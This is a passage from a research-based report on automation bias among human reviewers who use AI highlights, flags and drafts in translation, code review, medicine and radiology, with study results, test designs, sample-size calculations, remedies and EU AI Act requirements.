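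Human highlights did barely better than automatic ones on the planted errors, and editors did not find them noticeably more useful. Most editors said that highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors, although the results on planted errors suggest otherwise. One editor called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Sarti and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy may not be enough to make highlights useful to professionals. This gives teams a reason to test cheap highlights with real editors before paying for better ones.

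### Developers with a ready-made code review

Programmers check each other's code before adding it to a product, and language models can now write such reviews. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, 28 of whom were working professionally at the time. The developers worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. The automatic comments appeared beside the relevant lines, so they acted as error flags with explanations.

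| | No automatic review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code covered by comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems, and developers kept most of what they were given. If they kept nine in ten of the planted problems GPT-4 had listed, they found only about a fifth of those it missed, compared with half of all planted problems when they worked alone. This estimate mixes averages with medians, and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder. Still, it fits the pattern of reviewers missing errors in unmarked areas better than the planted translation errors do.

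The locations of the comments support that reading. Developers who started from the same automatic review tended to stay near its comments, while those who worked without one commented on many different parts of the code.

No difference in time was statistically significant, but automatic reviews clearly did not save much time. Even developers with a complete and correct review had to read each comment and check it against the code. Detection rates were similar, but that result is uncertain because the statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's reviews either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem.

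Results from everyday work also show little sign that automatic reviews save time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industrial study, found that developers took longer overall to complete proposed changes after automatic reviews were introduced, perhaps because they spent time fixing what the reviews pointed out. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed changes in which developers acted on many automatic comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones.

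Highlights can draw experts' attention even when they give no hint of an error. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but a coloured label attributed some of it to a language model. Participants looked at complex code for up to 60% longer when it was labelled, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The label also showed a prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found.

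### Reviewers who judge clinical trials

Medical researchers who combine the results of clinical trials must first judge each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design distorted the result. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) tested RobotReviewer, a program that suggests these judgements and highlights the supporting text. Forty-one volunteers, most of them experienced, each assessed two articles with the program's help and two without.

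The average time fell from 824 seconds to 755, or 8%. After adjusting for differences between people, the researchers estimated a saving of 25% (95% confidence interval: 8% to 38%). The two figures differ partly because a few very long assessments strongly affect a simple average. The adjusted figure better reflects a typical assessment.

Reviewers accepted 91% of the judgements and 62% of the highlights without change. The researchers calculated the highlights' recall (90%) and precision (87%) using each reviewer's final version as the correct answer, so a reviewer who accepted everything unread would have given the program a perfect score. The study shows a saving in time but cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell. Half of the reviewers agreed that the program improved the quality of assessments, but this is their opinion rather than a measurement of quality.

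Experts sometimes accept less. In *ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025), two specialists assessed 276 trials of children's health care using answers, explanations and source passages from GPT-3.5. They replaced 42.4% of its answers. The system alone would have rated 101 of the trials as high risk, but the specialists rated only 47 that way. This system used a newer and more detailed questionnaire and was very cautious, so its mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The correction rates of 9% and 42% are hard to interpret without knowing how often each system was wrong.

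### Wrong advice and years of experience

The best-known test of whether experience protects reviewers from automation bias is the 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels.

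| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Harmless brain scans called normal, no AI | The same scans with false AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI's mammogram ratings were right. When the ratings were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. A trial that used only correct suggestions would therefore have made novices look as safe as experts.

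Unlike the mammography experiment, the brain-scan study included readings without advice. False marks strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the marks could still have a moderate effect on experts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar difference among trainees. In cases of breast cancer, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees, while the accuracy of those who had completed a placement in breast imaging stayed about the same.

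Most of this protection is against commission errors, in which the reader follows bad advice. Experience may offer less protection when the aid fails to flag a problem. In the eye-tracking study that AuntMinnie reports, mammogram readers dismissed many false prompts but caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed. As with the alarms in section 2, false marks are easier to notice than missing ones.

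Suppose an expert in the running task rejects no more of the correct flagged answers than a reviewer without flags would, but skims the unflagged answers as the original reviewer did. Mistaken rejections would fall by 18 and overall accuracy would rise from 91.4% to 93.2%, but the detection rate would stay at 54%.

### Doctors who correct drafted messages

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor then edits each draft and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts eased their workload.

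Most studies measured how much text changed, not whether dangerous statements remained, so frequent editing may not indicate careful review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test with messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4 correctly identified the writer 76% of the time when a parent or another adult had written the message. If a draft addresses the wrong person, a doctor could improve its tone without noticing the error, and the message would still be recorded as edited.

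Expert correction of medical notes is valuable but limited. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to remember something that the note does not contain. The note has no words to flag when a symptom is missing, but a program could highlight the symptom in a transcript of the conversation.

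### What expertise changes

As section 2 suggested, specialists often judge an aid's advice against an opinion they already hold. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers for a machine learning conference who had received AI suggestions for improving their reviews after submitting them. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement, which can mean rejecting good advice as well as bad.

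Experts may also trust AI less after bad experiences with it or with earlier tools. During the planning of *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist warned the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust AI as a result. Some translators in *QE4PE* stopped relying on the highlights after finding errors that the highlights had missed. They went back to checking every sentence, which protects accuracy but gives up the time saving.

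Professionals can also lose their licence, their job or a lawsuit over a missed error, whereas a crowd worker mostly risks a rejected task. Dratsch suggested in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release that people rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their decisions. None of the experiments above varied accountability, so they cannot show how much it helps. Accountability could even encourage some commission errors, since a doctor may find it harder to defend a mistake made by overruling a recorded warning than one made by following it.

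Knowledge and responsibility do not give experts more time or let them pay attention to more at once. The developers stayed close to GPT-4's comments despite an average of 11 years of programming experience. The pathology experts in section 4 gave more weight to the AI's estimates when they had to hurry.

### When experts disagree about the answer

All these accuracy figures depend on someone knowing the right answer. Some planted errors are clearly wrong, such as a program in the code review experiment that was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8. But many remarks in real reviews are matters of opinion, such as whether a method needs more comments.

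Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the severity of the problems. The developers' agreement was 0.315 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they gave opposite ratings to only 5% of problems. The finding that GPT-4's additional comments were mostly minor depends on these ratings. In the study by Hevia and colleagues, two specialists answered 440 questions about 20 trials, and their agreement was 0.40 on the same kind of scale. Both had used the same AI suggestions, which should, if anything, have increased their agreement.

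Experts may disagree because they apply different standards or because each is inconsistent. Asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart. When some of the translators in the study by Zouhar and colleagues repeated their work two months later without the program's marks, their new scores had a correlation of only 0.222 with their old ones, compared with 0.376 between different translators. If stable differences in standards caused most of the disagreement, translators should have agreed with themselves much more than with each other. Inconsistency therefore seems to have been the larger problem, at least for segments this short.

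When experts disagree mainly because their judgements are inconsistent, a correct answer may still exist, and combining the judgements of several independent experts can approach it. If they instead apply different standards, averaging produces a compromise that may match no expert's view. For example, one translator may prefer a literal medical translation and another a readable one, and both can be right for different clients. A highlight on the literal phrase is then correct for one reviewer and wrong for the other.

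A correct flag can count as false when other experts' marks serve as the answer key (see Section 1). For the same reason, a reviewer or program can score lower by becoming better than those experts.

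## How can a team tell whether highlights improve review or only speed it up?

Disagreement over the right answer matters less when a team plants some of the errors itself. If someone changes the year the Suez Canal opened from 1869 to 1859 in a correct answer, the team doesn't need experts to decide whether a reviewer should have caught it. A fair test of highlights needs planted errors like this, a group of reviewers who work without highlights, and enough judgements to detect a drop in accuracy.

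### Setting up the comparison

The team first assigns reviewers at random to work with or without highlights. Both groups should get the same answers, pay, instructions and access to sources. It is safest to assign people after they accept the work and to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, because highlights changed who stayed for the job on the crowdsourcing platform in section 5.

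Specialist teams are often too small to compare a group that uses highlights with one that doesn't. When each group has only three translators, as in one of the studies in section 7, one unusual translator can change the result. Each specialist can instead review some batches with highlights and others without, in random order, though habits from one condition may carry over into the other.

A third group could see highlights on randomly chosen passages. Some of the crowd workers in section 5 sped up even when every highlight was useless. If random highlights save as much time as real ones, reviewers are probably stopping sooner, and the real highlights are not helping them find evidence.

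### Planting errors

Some of the planted errors should be marked and others left unmarked. If the program decides which ones to mark, the errors it misses may also be harder for people to see, a problem that affected the mammogram studies in section 3. The team can avoid this by choosing at random, for each planted error and each reviewer, whether the error is marked. Any difference in detection is then due to the mark. Random marking does not measure the program's real recall, so the team also has to run the program on unaltered answers and count how many of the real errors it marks. The formula in section 4 combines the two results.

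Some planted errors should be omissions, because a highlight has no obvious place to mark something the text leaves out. Highlights could therefore help reviewers catch factual errors but not omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that nothing in a draft shows that a controlling precedent is missing, so a lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

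Errors should also be about as common as they are in real work, because people search less thoroughly when errors are rare. Planting 100 errors among the correct answers in the running task would raise the share of wrong answers from 10% to 20%. A team that has already checked the batch could keep the share at 10% by correcting 50 of the real errors and planting 50 new ones.

Planted errors never perfectly resemble real ones, so the team needs a second check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends a blind audit, in which independent auditors look for errors in both groups' finished work without knowing which group produced it. The auditors should not see the highlights either, or they may overlook the same errors as the reviewers.

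### What to measure

A team needs to measure detection rates separately for marked and unmarked errors, and mistaken rejections separately for flagged and unflagged answers, because reviewers who follow the highlights without judging them can still score well on a single total. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well, although they are only complying with it. Appropriate reliance means telling good advice from bad and acting accordingly.

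To compare review time, the team should use the total hours each group spent on the same number of items, since that total matters to a manager who pays by the hour. The change in time on a typical task can mislead. Lijo constructs an example in which an AI tool makes a typical task about 10% slower but reduces total hours by about 10%, because it saves time on the long tasks.

Time per caught error is useful only alongside the detection rate, because it can fall even when reviewers miss more errors, as happens in the running task.

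The team should repeat the test after a few weeks of practice, because the raters who checked Gemini's sentences in section 6 no longer benefited from evidence once many of them had more experience. It should also repeat the test when the highlighting program or the model that writes the answers changes. Between tests, the team can monitor the effect of highlights with little extra effort by sending reviewers a random one in 20 items without them.

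### Why "no significant difference" does not show equal accuracy

Suppose two groups of reviewers each make 200 independent judgements. The group without highlights gets 75% right, and the group with them gets 72% right. The difference is far from significant (p is about 0.5), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 6. This result doesn't show that highlights had no effect on accuracy, because the test was too small to rule out a serious loss.

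A non-inferiority test checks whether the loss is smaller than a limit the team chose in advance. If the limit is three points, highlights pass when the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the loss is below that. Highlights that cause a three-point loss then have a 5% chance of passing. If the test has 80% power, highlights that cause no loss have an 80% chance of passing.

If accuracy is 75%, the number of judgements needed in each group is

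n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 2,580.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% error rate and the 80% power. With a test this size, highlights would pass if they lowered measured accuracy by no more than about one point.

This calculation assumes that every judgement is independent. Some reviewers are more careful than others, so judgements by the same person tend to be alike, and each extra one adds less information. If each reviewer makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the team needs about 5,020 judgements, or roughly 250 reviewers, per group.

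Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for many teams. The flags in the running task would easily pass a non-inferiority test on overall accuracy, even though they lower the detection rate by 16 points. A limit on the loss in detection rate would prevent this, but detection can only be measured on wrong answers, which are rare.

| Loss to rule out | Judgements per group |
|---|---|
| 3 points of overall accuracy, starting from 75% | 2,580 |
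| The same, with 20 correlated judgements per reviewer | 5,020 |
| 5 points of detection rate, starting from 70%, with 10% of answers wrong | 10,400 |
| 3 points of detection rate, starting from 70%, with 10% of answers wrong | 28,900 |

The last two rows assume independent judgements, so real tests would need to be larger. At four minutes each, 10,400 judgements would take nearly 700 hours. Few teams will spend that long, so many will have to accept a wider limit or make errors more common in the test than in real work. More frequent errors could make reviewers more vigilant than they normally are.

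A test too small to show that highlights are harmless can still detect a large loss. If the true detection rates were 70% without highlights and 54% with them, as in the running task, a test with about 110 wrong answers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At the normal prevalence of wrong answers, each group would need about 1,100 answers in total.

### What is the saved time worth?

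If highlights save time but let more errors through, the team has to decide how much a missed error matters. Lijo proposes reporting a break-even cost, which is the time saved per item divided by the additional errors missed per item. In the running task, flags save one minute per answer and let through 16 more errors per 1,000 answers:

1 / 0.016 = 62.5 minutes per missed error.

At $90 an hour, this comes to about $94, so flags are worth using only if a missed error costs less than that to fix. The flags also prevent 50 mistaken rejections. If redoing a rejected answer costs $10, the break-even cost rises to $125.

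The same reasoning applies to a team that wants to skip reviewing unflagged answers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them are wrong, the team would have to audit about 300 at random and find no errors. In the running task, where about 4.5% of unflagged answers are wrong, it would almost certainly find errors.

A team can also use the saved time for more reviews. In one of the crowdsourcing experiments in section 5, highlights cut review time by 44%. At that rate, three judgements without highlights take as long as 3/0.56, or about 5.4, with them. The team could therefore replace a majority vote of three people with a vote of five at no extra cost, provided it pays reviewers for their time and not per item.

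If each reviewer is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three reviewers is right 84.4% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 89.6% of the time. Faster reviews would then produce better decisions even though no individual reviewer became more accurate.

Shared highlights can undo most of this gain, because a bad highlight may mislead every voter in the same way. If 15% of items have a bad highlight that cuts individual accuracy to 40%, individual accuracy on the other items must be about 81% for the average to remain 75%.

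| Items | Share of items | One person right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad highlight | 15% | 40% | 32% |
| Other items | 85% | 81% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 85.6% |

The five votes now give 85.6%, barely better than three votes without highlights. Adding voters would not solve the problem, because on items with a bad highlight, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. With a very large number of voters, the overall figure would settle at 85%.

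A test that measured only individual accuracy would show no difference between these two cases, so the team should also measure the majority vote's accuracy and how often reviewers make the same mistake. Some items are hard for everyone even without highlights, so the figures that assume independent errors are best cases. Merging highlights from several sources, or having some reviewers work without highlights, may reduce the shared error.

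### Judging before seeing the cues

One way to protect reviewers' judgement is to make them form an opinion before they see any cues. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two similar designs, together called cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once, while others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

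| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with immediate suggestions to 67% with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The AI gave a verdict with an explanation, so forcing could have a smaller effect with highlights.

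People can also abandon a correct first judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 crowd workers, participants answered questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o. On law school admission test questions, when wrong advice differed from their first answer, they switched to it 56% of the time. The questions were very hard, and only 36% of first answers were correct, so many people had little reason to trust themselves.

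The main drawback of judging answers before seeing the highlights is that it saves no time, because the reviewer has already done a full review. In the running task, the reviewer working alone catches 70 of the 100 wrong answers, and 18 of the 30 missed ones are flagged. If a second look at the 120 flagged answers takes two minutes each and recovers half of those 18, the reviewer catches 79 errors in 71 hours instead of 70 errors in 67 hours. A team that needs accuracy might gladly spend the extra four hours, but most teams use highlights to save time.

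### Showing cues on request

A reviewer can also search the image first and click on anything suspicious to see whether the program marked it. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports two experiments with students who searched mammogram-like images for a letter T. In the first, 30 students saw the marks from the start and were much more likely to miss targets that the software had not marked, especially when only 10% of the images had a target. In the second, 31 other students saw a mark only after clicking on a region. The software's misses did not affect their performance, and the marks gave a small but significant benefit when targets were rare.

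*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports a study in which four radiologists and five other trained readers examined 120 mammogram cases, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. When readers clicked on a region, the software showed its mark, if it had one, and a suspicion score. At low rates of mistaken recall, readers located an average of 34.8% of the cancers with this help and 25.1% without it. Reading time was almost the same, at about 85 seconds a case.

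The radiologists gained much less than the other readers, improving from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the marks. On-request marks also cannot help with a place the reviewer never considers. On average, the readers left five of the 41 correct marks unopened and did not report the cancers there. Neither experiment compared on-request marks with marks shown from the start in the same group of people.

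On-request cues seem the most promising of these remedies for teams that want accuracy, because they leave the search to the reviewer and help with the judgement. For example, a reviewer checking a text could click on a doubtful sentence to see the relevant source passage. These cues do little for speed, although they may save time if opening the source is slow.

### Hiding marks with low confidence

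Many programs can hide low-confidence flags, which reduces false alarms but leaves more errors unflagged. Suppose hiding half of the flags in the running task leaves 60, of which 45 are on real errors. Precision rises from 50% to 75%, but recall falls from 60% to 45%. If reviewers catch flagged and unflagged errors at the same rates as before, the detection rate falls from 54% to 44%. Even if greater trust in the remaining flags leads them to catch 95% of flagged errors, the detection rate is only 51%.

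The evidence for hiding low-confidence marks is indirect. The radiologists in section 3 did better with fewer false marks, but the software in that comparison found the same share of abnormalities either way. Hiding marks also requires a meaningful confidence score, which some of the models in section 6 lacked. The approach makes most sense when false marks waste a lot of time and reviewers already check unmarked text well.

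Highlights can instead mark where a model is uncertain. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group saw red or pink highlights on words that GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. Another saw a sentence reminding them to verify the advice, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the law school questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer.

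| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

People with highlights followed less incorrect advice and less correct advice, though the drop for correct advice was not statistically significant. They also took longer over the advice, found it less helpful and gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected it. Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. That improvement appeared on these questions but not on a second task, estimating quantities, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

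### Pauses and forced reflection

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a pause that appeared only when a user's trust in the AI rose above eight out of ten. The user had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before deciding. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

A ten-second pause on each of the 880 unflagged answers would take about two and a half hours, a small part of the 17 hours that flags save. But ten seconds is not enough to open and read a source. A pause may help people who already know enough to notice the problem, but it would only delay others. The program would also need some way to measure trust.

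Designers can get reviewers to think more actively, for example by asking them why an answer might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that earlier research found that such questions reduce over-reliance. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Reviewers who check hundreds of items a day may start typing the same reason every time.

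### Accountability, warnings and training

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may have little effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave people different instructions before they used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Compared with people who received general information, those who read about possible system errors checked the evidence more, but those who read about their own responsibility did not.

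The experiment tested a written instruction, which is much weaker than a supervisor who audits the work. Real accountability requires those audits, which cost money. Accountability may also make reviewers reject too much correct output if they get more blame for missed errors than for mistaken rejections.

Warnings are easy to add, but people can learn to ignore them. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts but no training. Four months later, regulators opened an investigation into the update. One crash cannot show how well warnings work in general, but people would probably stop noticing a permanent notice above every AI answer even faster than an alert in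 a moving car.

Training should teach reviewers how often the program fails, and where. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, people who underestimate the error rate tenfold lose nearly five times as much time overall as people who overestimate it tenfold, once the model includes the time spent fixing missed errors. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A wrong estimate may change how much people check less than it changes how much an AI model following explicit costs checks.

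In one of the cockpit studies in section 2, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Seeing an aid fail may work better than being told that it can, since operators who had seen a failure in training checked the aid more carefully. This suggests giving reviewers a practice batch in which the highlights leave some errors unmarked, then showing them which ones they missed. The practice takes paid time, needs new examples as the program changes, and may have to be repeated as its effect fades.

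### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it.

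These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A team that checks chatbot answers for training data will usually fall outside both categories.

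The Act does not specify how a provider should make people aware. Official technical standards may eventually do so, but the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the Act's duty on automation bias as a requirement only to give notice. They argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective. They also note that the explicit duty falls on the provider, which controls the interface and instructions, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload, staffing and much of the training. Pressure to prevent over-reliance could also make people reject too many correct outputs.

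Knowing that an aid can fail is unlikely to be enough to prevent automation bias. The students in section 2's flight simulation knew this and even underestimated the aid's accuracy, yet nearly all followed at least one wrong instruction. People selecting job applicants did check more when given information about errors, so it is worth providing. But a reviewer who knows about automation bias still doesn't know which of the 880 unflagged answers are wrong, and checking them takes time that the highlights were supposed to save.

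Awareness is also hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it, and they expect courts to rely on expert testimony, perhaps supported by records of how long each decision took. Those records could show that a reviewer worked quickly, but not whether this made the review less accurate. A randomised test with planted errors would give experts much stronger evidence.
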